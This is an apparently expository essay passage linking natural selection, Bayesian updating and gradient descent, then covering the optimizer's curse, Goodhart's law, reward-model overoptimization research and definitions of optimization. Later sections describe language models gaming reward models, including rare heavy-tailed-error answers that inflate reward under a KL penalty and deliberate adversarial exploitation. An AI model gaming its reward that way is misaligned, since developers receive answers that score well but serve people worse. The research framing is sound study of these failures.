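| Training a reward model to predict which answers people prefer | A set of human comparisons | Fixed loss |
| Reinforcement learning with an unchanging reward model or an automatic checker | The language model's own answers | Fixed reward, changing data |
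| Training against another model that is also learning, such as one that searches for harmful answers | Both models | A game |

The pretraining loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigned to the actual next token, so pretraining is a form of maximum likelihood estimation. If the model sees each text only once, its loss on a new batch, measured before the update, also estimates the population risk. Computing time is then often the main constraint, as in Bottou and Bousquet's large-scale case. Training stages with a fixed loss function still leave a choice among solutions, and the loss alone does not determine what the resulting model pursues, if anything.

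During reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, partly because the answers can get worse even as the reward model's score keeps rising. Some developers also collect new human comparisons between rounds and update the reward model, so the objective changes from one round to the next. A higher score in a later round need not mean a better answer, since a different reward model produced it. This is not a direct contest like the xy game, because developers train the reward model to match people's judgements rather than to lower the language model's score.

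## Equations shared by natural selection, Bayesian updating and gradient descent

Natural selection, Bayesian inference and gradient descent share some equations. If two processes obey the same equation under the same conditions, any result derived from it holds for both. But the conditions are often narrow, and the equations leave out much of what people want to know about an organism or a trained model.

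### One calculation, two readings

Multiplying 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 respectively, then dividing each product by their total, 0.38, gives 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421.

The same calculation can describe a generation of natural selection or a Bayesian update. Suppose three strains of bacteria make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a population, and an antibiotic leaves 20%, 40% and 80% of them alive, respectively. Multiplying each strain's share by its survival rate gives 0.10, 0.12 and 0.16, which add up to 0.38, the mean fitness of the population. Dividing each product by 0.38 gives the strains' shares among the survivors, about 26%, 32% and 42%. Now suppose a doctor gives three diagnoses the prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a test result has probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 depending on which diagnosis is right. The same arithmetic gives the posterior probabilities of the diagnoses, and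 0.38 is the overall probability of the test result.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the effect of natural selection on a type's share of the population as q′ = wq, where q is the current share, q′ is the new share and w is the type's fitness divided by the mean fitness. He counts Bayesian updating as a special case of the same mathematical structure.

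The match between natural selection and Bayesian updating holds over many rounds, because fitnesses multiply across generations just as likelihoods multiply across independent observations. A single zero therefore eliminates a type or a hypothesis, however well it did before. One drought can kill every plant of a type, and one observation with zero probability under a hypothesis reduces that hypothesis's probability to zero.

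The match with Bayesian updating fails if fitness depends on how common the types are. In the Hawk–Dove game with a baseline fitness of 2, hawks have fitness 4 − 3h and doves have 3 − h, where h is the share of hawks. If h is 0.2, hawks are fitter (3.4 against 2.8) and their share rises to 0.23. If h is 0.8, doves are fitter (2.2 against 1.6) and the share of hawks falls to 0.74. To update in the same way, the doctor would have to count the same test result as evidence for a diagnosis when the diagnosis had seemed unlikely, and against it when it had seemed likely. Bayes' rule doesn't allow this, because a likelihood does not depend on the hypothesis's prior probability.

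Bayes' rule also needs an addition to represent mutation, because mutation can produce types that the population lacked, while the rule never gives probability to a hypothesis that had none. The closest match is the way a navigator tracks a ship that drifts at random. The navigator uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the ship's possible positions after each sighting, and spreads those probabilities out between sightings to allow for the drift, much as mutation spreads out a population between rounds of selection. Recombination does not fit even this extended version, because the types it produces depend on which pairs of organisms mate.

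### The Price equation

George Price published a more general equation in 1970. Let zᵢ be the value of some trait for type i, such as the length of a strain's cells, and let z̄ be the population's mean. After one generation, the shares change from qᵢ to qᵢ′ and the values from zᵢ to zᵢ′. The change in the mean is

Δz̄ = Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ.

Subtracting and adding Σqᵢ′zᵢ gives

Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ).

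Since qᵢ′ = wᵢqᵢ and the mean of w is 1, the first sum is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if types with high values of z tend to be fitter. The second sum is the average change in z within types, weighted by fitness. The Price equation is therefore

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Suppose the three strains have cells 1, 2 and 3 micrometres long. The antibiotic raises the mean length from 1.70 to 2.16 micrometres, so the covariance is about 0.46. If each survivor's descendants are 0.1 micrometres shorter than it was, the second term is −0.1 and the mean rises by 0.36.

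The equation is an identity, derived from the definition of a mean by subtracting and adding back the same quantity. It also holds for pebbles on a beach, with w set to zero for those the sea carries off. Frank therefore describes it as notation for change. It makes no prediction on its own, because w comes from counting what survived. This is the triviality problem again, in which someone chooses the objective after seeing the outcome. To predict anything, a biologist has to estimate fitness from something else, such as the known effect of the antibiotic. Predicting the generation after next also requires a new covariance, which the equation does not supply.

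It does help to show where gradients come from. Draw the best-fitting straight line through a plot of relative fitness against the trait. The covariance equals the slope of that line multiplied by the variance of the trait. As the types become more alike, the slope of the line approaches the slope of the fitness function at the mean. A population with little variation therefore moves uphill by approximately

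variance × gradient.

This has the form of a gradient ascent step (gradient descent with the sign reversed), with the variance as the step size. An engineer chooses the step size in training, whereas a population's variance depends on its mutations and its history.

### Lande's equation

Organisms inherit many traits together. The biologist Russell Lande covered this case in the 1970s with the equation

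Δz̄ = G∇ ln W̄,

where z̄ is now a list of trait means and W̄ is mean fitness. ∇ ln W̄ lists the slopes of the logarithm of mean fitness, one for each trait mean. G is a table with the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the heritable covariances between traits elsewhere.

Suppose selection favours longer and shallower beaks in a population of birds, with slopes of 1 for length and −0.5 for depth. Each trait has a heritable variance of 1, but genes that lengthen the beak usually deepen it too, so the covariance is 0.9. The changes are

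length: 1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.55

depth: 0.9 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.4.

Beak depth increases by 0.4 although selection favours shallower beaks. A biologist who inferred the direction of selection from the change in depth would get it backwards. Mean fitness still rises, since the slopes imply a gain in its logarithm of 0.55 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.35. Without covariance between the traits, the changes would have been 1 and −0.5, and the gain 1.25.

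If the covariance were 1, length and depth could only change by equal amounts. Slopes of 1 and −1 would then produce no change, even though the population had not reached a fitness peak.

The equation requires the traits to follow a normal distribution, a condition that Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, takes from Lande's work. For a normal distribution, the slope of log mean fitness equals the slope of the best-fitting line for relative fitness, and the Price equation then gives the result. Deriving it this way takes three more assumptions:

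- The heritable and non-heritable parts of the traits are independent, and each follows a normal distribution.
- Offspring inherit the heritable part without any systematic shift, so the second term of the Price equation is zero.
- The fitness of an organism with given traits does not depend on the population's average.

The dusty zebras violate the last assumption. Suppose a zebra's log fitness is 0.1z − 0.3z̄, where z is its own speed and z̄ is the herd's average speed. In any herd, faster zebras are fitter than slower ones, so the average speed rises. But log mean fitness falls by 0.2 for each unit of average speed, so Lande's equation would predict that the average speed falls.

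Grimmer describes the equation as "literally gradient ascent", which is fair under these assumptions if G is taken into account. Machine-learning researchers call such a table a preconditioner. The earlier two-weight model used a simple form of preconditioning when it made the steps for one weight nine times as large, which changed where training ended. G can change between generations, so a forecast that holds it fixed becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends.

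### Random mutations that follow the gradient

Lande's equation describes a population that already varies. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, instead start with one neural network and mutate it repeatedly:

1. Add a separate random number to each parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ².
2. Keep the new network if its loss is no higher. If the loss is higher by ΔU, keep it with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise return to the old network.
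3. Repeat.

The number β sets how strictly the procedure rejects harmful mutations. Mutations are equally likely to point in every direction, but the procedure rejects some that point uphill, and more of them where the slope is steeper, so the average movement is downhill. For very small mutations, Whitelam and colleagues prove that this average movement equals a gradient-descent step of βσ²/2 times the slope. Each step also includes random noise with variance σ².

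The noise can be much larger than the average movement. If σ is 0.01, β is 10 and the slope is 1, the average movement is 0.0005 per step, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The accumulated movement takes about 400 steps to match the standard deviation of the accumulated noise, when both are 0.2. Whitelam and colleagues claim equivalence to ordinary gradient descent only for the average over many independent runs.

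If β is infinite, the procedure never accepts a higher loss. The average movement is still directly downhill, but its length is σ/√(2π) however steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues tested this version on a 90-parameter network that had to reproduce a sine wave. They compared the average of 1,000 runs with a matching form of gradient descent and found that the correspondence also appears with mutations of ordinary size.

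Two procedures with closely matching steps can still end at different points. On the function x⁴ − 4x² + x, gradient descent from x = 2 stops in the shallower valley, at 1.35. With β = 1, the mutation procedure sometimes accepts uphill moves and eventually crosses into the deeper valley. It can also cross back, but in the long run it spends time at each point in proportion to e^(−f(x)). It therefore spends about 14 times as long in the deeper valley as in the shallower one. Averaging the runs does not remove this difference, because the average position can lie between the valleys, where there are few runs.

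*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) begins with a population genetics model named after John Gillespie and Allen Orr. In this model, each organism has one copy of each gene, selection is strong compared with chance, and mutations are so rare that each one has time to spread through the whole population before the next arises. The corresponding algorithms test random changes to a network one at a time and keep only improvements.

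As N grows without limit, the best of N small random changes, judged on one batch of data, provably converges to a step of stochastic gradient descent on that batch. The result requires that the loss be smooth nearby, that its gradient not be zero, and that the steps be very small. Among short steps of equal length, the one directly down the gradient lowers the loss most, and with enough random attempts, one will land very close to it.

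Finding a direction close to the gradient can take a very large number of random tries. By a formula that Kucharavy and colleagues give, the chance that a random direction lies within 60 degrees of the gradient is one in four with 3 parameters, but only about one in 20 million with 100. They consider an infinite population neither realistic nor necessary in practice, and they treat the error from a finite one as noise, like the noise that small batches of data add to training. Their theorem does not cover algorithms that combine parameters from several tested candidates, such as the well-known genetic algorithm with recombination.

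### Frank's general law

Frank tries to cover all these processes with one equation, which he calls the force-metric-bias law:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here θ is a list of parameters or mean traits. The force f is usually the gradient of performance, the metric M rescales it, the bias b covers changes that do not come directly from the force, and ξ is random noise with mean zero. Frank obtains the first two terms on the right from the two terms of the Price equation and then adds the noise. Some of his examples are:

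| Process | Force f | Metric M | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Downhill slope of the loss | Fixed step size | None |
| Newton's method | Downhill slope of the loss | Inverse of the curvature | None |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Downhill slope of the loss | Fixed step size | Continuation of earlier steps |
| Adam | Downhill slope of the loss | A separate scale for each parameter, based on past slopes | Continuation of earlier steps |
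| Natural selection | Slope of fitness on the traits | Covariances of the traits | Changes between parents and offspring |

Frank explains the product Mf as the best compromise between improving performance and moving a long way. Formally, Mf is the change Δ that maximizes

f·Δ − ½ΔᵀM⁻¹Δ,

where the second term is the cost of distance. For the birds' beaks, changes of 0.55 and 0.4 score 0.175. Following the slopes directly, with changes of 1 and −0.5, scores about −4.4, because moving against the strong covariance is very costly. Each step is thus the solution of a small optimization problem. But, as with the light ray, this does not show that anything compared the possible steps.

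Grimmer criticizes the law as "taxonomic rather than generative". Biologists can use it to label the parts of a given algorithm, but not to work out what kind of reproduction, mortality or fitness function would produce that algorithm, or whether any could. Grimmer's main example is the noise, which Frank adds to complete the law instead of deriving it from chance events in a population. The criticism is sound, because any change can go into the bias term, so no algorithm could fail to fit. Frank says that the law is a notational partition of change and that its value lies in the connections it reveals, such as the shared role of M in Newton's method and in selection.

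### Grimmer's lineages

Grimmer works in the opposite direction, deriving algorithms from a model of evolution. In his model, reproduction is asexual, mutations are equally likely in every direction, and a genotype's fitness does not depend on how common it is. Each generation, selection multiplies the number of organisms with each genotype by that genotype's fitness, and mutation then spreads the organisms out across genotypes.

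Tracking the whole population is difficult, so a "Darwinian Lineage Simulation" follows a small part of it. A lineage that starts with one individual has no variance, so selection cannot move its mean in the first generation. Mutation then gives it a variance of μ², and in the next generation its mean moves by μ² times the slope of log fitness. In the generation after that, the variance is 2μ² and the mean moves twice as far for the same slope.

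The calculation is accurate only while the lineage is narrow compared with the curvature of the fitness function. To keep it narrow, the simulation picks a random sub-population each generation and follows only that one. The mean of the chosen sub-population differs from the mean of the lineage by a random amount, which plays the role of genetic drift, the effect of chance on the make-up of a population. For example, a forest fire may kill the only deer that have a useful new mutation. If σ² is the variance of the tracked group, the variance of the drift in one generation must be

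μ² − (new σ² − old σ²).

Since σ² is also the step size, the variance of the noise depends on how much the step size changes. Suppose μ² is 0.001. If the step size stays the same, the noise has variance 0.001. If the step size falls from 0.010 to 0.008, the noise has variance 0.003. The step size cannot grow by more than 0.001 in a generation, because a variance cannot be negative.

Stochastic gradient descent with this noise simulates one evolving lineage, up to the approximations above. The same is true of many preconditioned methods, if the preconditioner does not depend on the current gradient. Simulating many lineages and weighting each by its accumulated fitness reproduces the whole population. Grimmer uses this to reconcile Fisher, who saw evolution as the predictable change of a large population, with Wright, who emphasized small groups that drift randomly.

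Adam does not fit without changes, because its momentum carries it on after the gradient has fallen to zero. Selection cannot move a population without differences in fitness, so only drift could do so. Grimmer makes three changes:

- The scale for each parameter depends on past gradients only, because the simulation must fix the shape of the sub-populations before it picks one.
- The noise follows the rule above.
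- A factor multiplies the momentum according to how well the current gradient agrees with past ones. The factor is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles (measured with Adam's own scaling) or if the current gradient is zero.

Past gradients can then strengthen the response to selection but cannot replace it. On a standard test function with a narrow, curving ridge, both Adam and the altered version reached the peak efficiently, while plain gradient ascent with noise mostly wandered.

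Grimmer argues that earlier results are less useful to biologists. Whitelam and colleagues take their acceptance rule from physics, where β is an inverse temperature, and population genetics has no such quantity. Kucharavy and colleagues start from population genetics, but their steps have no preconditioner. Grimmer's own assumptions are restrictive too, since they exclude sexual reproduction and any competition in which success depends on what others do.

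His framework also shows that the gradient form depends partly on how one divides the population. If a simulation follows a single individual per generation, the variance is always zero and the gradient term disappears. Each lineage is then a pure random walk, and selection appears only in the weights that set each lineage's contribution to the population. This description gives the same population as one in which every lineage climbs the gradient.

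### A dispute about the limit results

Oly Sourbut and a critic who writes as nostalgebraist disagreed about how much such equivalences mean. Sourbut considered a parent that produces an exact copy and a mutant, one of which becomes the next parent. The average step points along the gradient if the fitness function is fixed, the genome is a list of continuous numbers, mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and there is no recombination. Sourbut called this a form of stochastic gradient descent and extended the argument informally to larger populations that exchange genes.

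Nostalgebraist replied that gradient descent with noise is stochastic gradient descent only if the noise comes from sampling data. Suppose the data on average favour no change to two parameters, but every example that pushes one up also pushes up the other. Stochastic gradient descent then always moves the two together, while random mutations move them independently. He added that the length of Sourbut's steps depends on the gradient in a way that ordinary gradient descent does not require. He also found the result unsurprising, because once mutations are symmetric and tiny, the gradient is the only direction left in the problem. Sourbut considered these differences minor for the conclusions at issue, noting that practical training methods also adjust their steps and that varied environments could produce correlated changes in evolution.

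The two-weight model suggests that the noise matters. Gradient descent from (0, 0) always ends at (1, 1), which predicts 1 for the input (1, 0). Under Whitelam and colleagues' procedure with σ = 0.01 and β = 10, the weights also wander along the line of zero loss, since nothing there favours one point over another. After 10,000 steps, the prediction for (1, 0) typically differs from 1 by about 0.7. The average prediction over many runs is still 1, but someone who trains one network gets only one of those runs. Nostalgebraist is therefore right about any question that depends on which low-loss model training finds, but Sourbut is right that the processes share more than randomness and local search, because the average direction of their steps agrees under specific, checkable conditions.

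*Genes did misalignment first* overlooks this distinction. It describes Sourbut's conditions as ones under which the same inputs lead to the same outputs, but the result concerns the average direction of a step. The essay then looks to the products of natural selection for lessons about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend.

The shared equations do not provide such lessons on their own, because they don't specify what the numbers represent. In the opening calculation, 0.421 is either the share of a strain that lives alongside two others or the doctor's confidence in one of three diagnoses, of which only one is right. Similarly, θ may be a list of average beak measurements or the connection strengths in a network. Changing a beak measurement by 0.02 alters the beak, while changing a connection strength by the same amount may alter the network's answers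 to many different questions. The equations also don't determine whether what the process produces has goals, since the Price equation holds for bacteria, which don't make plans, as well as for humans, who do.

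## Selecting on an imperfect measure

Some conclusions carry over from one field to another. For example, an option chosen for its high score on a noisy measure is usually worse than the score suggests. This depends only on the options' true values, the errors in measuring them and the choice by score, so we can check whether it applies to sheep, investments or a language model's answers without deciding whether anything is "optimizing".

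### The best of a hundred

Suppose an employer tests 100 applicants and hires the one with the highest score. Each score is the applicant's true ability plus an error. Ability and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. But the hired person's ability averages only half of that, about 1.77.

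The factor of one half follows from symmetry. Ability and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so for any given score s they have the same expected value. They add up to s, so each averages s/2.

If the variances differ, write V for ability, E for error and T = V + E for the score, and let

b = Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(E)).

Since V and E are independent, the covariance of V and T is Var(V). The covariance of V − bT and T is therefore Var(V) − b Var(T) = 0. For normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the average of V − bT is still zero among people with high T. The expected ability of someone with score s is therefore bs, which is closer to the mean than s. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. If the error variance is 3 instead of 1, b is 1/4.

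Hiring by score is still much better than hiring at random, which gives an average ability of 0. An employer who could observe ability directly would get an average of 2.51. With 10,000 applicants, the top score averages 5.45 and the ability of the person hired averages 2.72. Choosing from more applicants widens the gap between score and ability, but it also raises the ability of the person hired.

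### The breeder's equation

Breeders use the same formula, although their measurements may contain no mistakes. Suppose a farmer breeds from the sheep with the heaviest fleeces. Fleece weight depends partly on genes and partly on things that lambs do not inherit, such as how well their parents ate. The breeder's equation is

response = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is how far the selected parents exceed the flock's average, and the response is how far their offspring exceed it. If the selected sheep have fleeces 1 kg heavier than average and heritability is 0.4, their lambs will grow fleeces about 0.4 kg heavier than average. If heritability is near zero, there is almost no response, no matter how strong the selection is (Walsh, 2016).

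Iowa State University's *Selection Response* derives heritability as the slope of the line that predicts offspring from the average of their two parents. The covariance between offspring and that average is half the additive genetic variance, and the variance of the average is half the trait's total variance, so the slope is additive variance divided by total variance. This ratio is the employer's b, with the inherited part of the trait in place of ability and the rest in place of error.

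The breeder's equation is the one-trait form of Lande's equation. As Houchmandzadeh stresses in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, it too relies strongly on a normal distribution, in this case of the parents' genotypes. *An exact form of the breeder's equation* uses the Price equation to split the full change into five components, and the breeder's equation gives only one of them.

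### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in business decisions. A firm estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average turn out worse than its estimate. With three equally good projects and independent normal errors, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates, and with ten projects it is 1.54.

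The general result does not require normal distributions or independent errors. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof. Let C be the chosen project and B the truly best one.

1. C's estimate is at least as high as B's, because the firm chose C.
2. C's true value is no higher than B's, because B is the best.
3. C's estimate therefore exceeds C's true value by at least as much as B's estimate exceeds B's true value.
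4. B's estimate is unbiased, so that last difference averages zero. The average overestimate for C is therefore zero or more.

The overestimate is smaller if one project is clearly better than the rest. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, it falls from 0.85 to 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler, who originally reported 0.22 and corrected it in 2007. Errors that the estimates share also matter less. If a company compares several ways to develop an oil field and overestimates the amount of oil, the mistake affects all the options and may not change which one looks best.

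Gelman (2026), in a post also called *The optimizer's curse*, emphasizes that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and that the decision may still be fine. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the projects come from the same distribution, the project with the highest estimate is still the best choice, but it may not be if reliability varies. Suppose true values have a standard normal prior. Project A has an estimate of 3 with error variance 1, and project B has an estimate of 2 with error variance 0.25. Their posterior means are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, so the firm should choose B.

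Smith and Winkler recommend ranking options by posterior mean, which removes the expected disappointment if the prior and the error variances are right. Ben-Haim asks where those distributions would come from. One answer is to estimate them from the data, as the James–Stein rule does. Mudd and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that their shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were badly wrong.

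### Many models and one validation set

Suppose an engineer has 100 models that would each misclassify 10% of new images, and compares them on a validation set of 1,000 images. The measured error rates have a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. If the measurement errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 7.6% on average, but the chosen model will still misclassify 10% of new images. In practice the difference between the two rates is usually smaller, because the models are tested on the same images and tend to misclassify the same difficult ones. An engineer who uses early stopping makes a similar choice among versions of one model.

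A test set that was not used to choose the model gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's performance. If the engineer then uses the test set to choose between models, its estimate for the model chosen this way will be biased too.

### Best-of-n sampling and reward models

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one a reward model scores highest. If the reward model's errors were independent normal noise with the same variance as the answers' quality, picking the highest-scoring of 100 answers would be the same problem as the employer's.

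In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied selection on an imperfect measure in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Because human ratings were too expensive, they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then used best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning to optimize for a proxy's score, and checked the results with the gold model.

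They measured the amount of optimization by d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution of answers from the original one. For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The fitted curves for the gain in gold score were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

with separate constants α and β for each method. In both cases the gold score rises at first and then falls. As an illustration, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, a larger n produces worse answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the fit was a real prediction.

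Using larger proxy models and training them on more comparisons led to higher gold scores that declined less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

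Shrinkage by a fixed proportion cannot explain the decline, because the expected gold score would then rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. The experiment also doesn't account for any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want.

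*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the quality of answers as independent normal draws and show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

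√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL. The square root appears because the largest of N standard normal draws averages about √(2 log N) when N is large. Best-of-n sampling has a KL of about log n, so its gain can grow only as √K. Similarly, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they cannot support a gain larger than that from picking the best of about 2M.

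To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M explained 99.0%, so this experiment does not show which logarithmic formula is right. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. Under both formulas, the returns to more data diminish quickly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

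The theory explains why the gold score has a ceiling but not why it declines. The proof that the ceiling is achievable uses the posterior mean of quality, given the comparisons, as the proxy. Allowing more optimization of a correct posterior mean cannot lower expected quality, for the same reason that Smith and Winkler's remedy works. A trained reward model can have errors that a correct posterior mean does not.

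### Heavy-tailed errors

Stricter selection can also make the result worse if errors are occasionally very large. Suppose a scanning fault adds 20 points to the score of one applicant in 1,000, regardless of ability.

| Applicants | Average ability of the person hired, no faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.1 |

Among 100 applicants, usually none has a faulty score. Among 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and if so, the person hired is almost certainly someone with a faulty score. Among 10,000, about ten have faulty scores, and the best of those ten is better than average, so the ability of the person hired recovers slightly.

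In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. With heavy-tailed errors there is always a small chance of an even larger error, so the recovery need not happen. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the minimum acceptable score eventually brings the expected true value back to that of an unselected option. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the minimum rises. How the two tails compare matters more than heaviness alone. If the true value and the error had the same heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, the symmetry argument would still give one half.

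Kwa and colleagues also show that a penalty on KL does not rule out this failure. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping KL small, by very rarely producing an answer with an enormous error. They tested two reward models and found mostly light tails, although one test was ambiguous. This failure therefore probably does not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, but it could occur with other reward functions.

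### Errors that depend on the true value

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that error and true value do not seem to be independent in practice. Dependence can reverse the effect of selection even when both are normal. Suppose applicants rate themselves, and the weaker ones exaggerate more. Ability has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their correlation is −0.75, so their covariance is −1.5. The expected ability for a score s is then s multiplied by

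(1 − 1.5)/(1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25.

The top score among 100 applicants still averages 3.55, but the top scorer's ability averages −0.89, which is lower than the average for a randomly chosen applicant. An employer who knew about the correlation could hire the lowest scorer instead.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) constructs a more extreme case. The error averages zero for every true value, but its tail is heaviest for the worst options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value of the selected option falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines harmful, useless and harmless selection without assuming that the error is independent of the true value.

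### Four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses a high error | The best of 100 applicants |
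| Extremal | The usual relation between score and goal does not hold at extreme scores | A wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit |
| Causal | Intervening changes the relation between score and goal | A teacher who raises grades without teaching more |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | People who breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones (a story that may not be true) |

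Plain shrinkage is the regressional effect. Manheim and Garrabrant say that it cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that it is the easiest to beat, using Bayes' rule. Each is right about a different loss. The employer can use Bayes' rule to correct the expected ability from 3.55 to 1.77, but only a better test can recover the difference between 1.77 and the 2.51 that perfect information would give. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) goes too far when it concludes that even weak optimization of a measure makes failure more likely. Under plain shrinkage, a good result is more likely with selection than without it, and only the score is misleading.

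The extremal effect is harder to correct, because data from ordinary cases may not show where the relation changes. Heavy-tailed errors do not fully match either type. As in the regressional case, the relation between score and goal never changes, but strong selection can still undo the benefit of weaker selection.

Choosing applicants with higher scores has a different effect on ability from raising applicants' scores. An applicant who scores 3 points more than another is, on average, 1.5 points more able. But if coaching raises an applicant's score by 3 points without teaching anything useful, the applicant's ability does not change, so the factor of one half does not apply.

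In the adversarial case, the errors change in response to the selection rule. Once applicants know which test decides who is hired, those who want the job most may pay for coaching, and a shrinkage factor estimated from earlier applicants will then correct their scores too little. Gao and colleagues thought that their models were too weak to exploit a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

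## Being optimized and being an optimizer

A language model that deliberately exploited a reward model would have to look for answers that raise its own score. Training that favours high scores does not by itself show that the model looks for such answers, because people can optimize an object that does not itself optimize anything. The standard example is a bottle cap, whose shape someone chose because it keeps water in the bottle. The cap itself is only a rigid object that stays in place.

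In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argues against defining an optimizer as a system that makes an objective score much higher than it would if the system were missing or did something random. By that definition, a bottle cap is an optimizer, because far more water stays in a bottle with a cap than without one. One could reply that a cap is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer, so Filan adds a second example, his liver, which is hard to describe in any terms. Without his liver he could not earn money, so his bank balance is much higher than it would otherwise be, but his liver is not optimizing his bank balance.

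Filan later pointed out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the same definition also leaves out some real optimizers. Suppose a chess program has an identical backup that takes over if the original fails. Removing the original would not change the results, so by this definition it is not an optimizer, even though it searches for good moves in every game.

Filan wanted a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that a programmer could check the code for optimization before running it. He later wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had produced one. *Defining optimization*, a page about research on the theory of agents, also reports that no formal definition is generally accepted. Several informal definitions exist, but they classify ordinary cases differently.

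### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to measure how large a set of outcomes is. If P is the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one, the optimization power is

log₂(1/P) bits.

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possible outcomes counts as 10 bits of optimization, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each additional bit halves that fraction.

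The number of bits depends heavily on which outcomes one includes. For the run of gradient descent on x⁴ − 4x² + x that stops at 1.35, about 15% of the numbers between −4 and 4 give a value at least as low, so the run achieves 2.7 bits. If the range is −40 to 40 instead, the share is about 1.5% and the same run achieves 6.0 bits. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay complained that the measure mostly reflects the size of the problem and doesn't count the attempts the process needed. The complaint is fair if the aim is to compare procedures, but the measure works for comparing two outcomes of the same problem.

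The choice of ranking is a bigger difficulty, because any sequence of 30 coin tosses achieves 30 bits under a ranking that puts that sequence first. Yudkowsky answers that one should attribute a ranking to a system only if doing so shortens the whole description of what the system does and no better description avoids the idea of optimization. For example, there is no need to suppose that a coin prefers heads if it is enough to know that it always lands heads. Describing a process as optimization is most useful when an observer can predict its result but not the steps that lead there.

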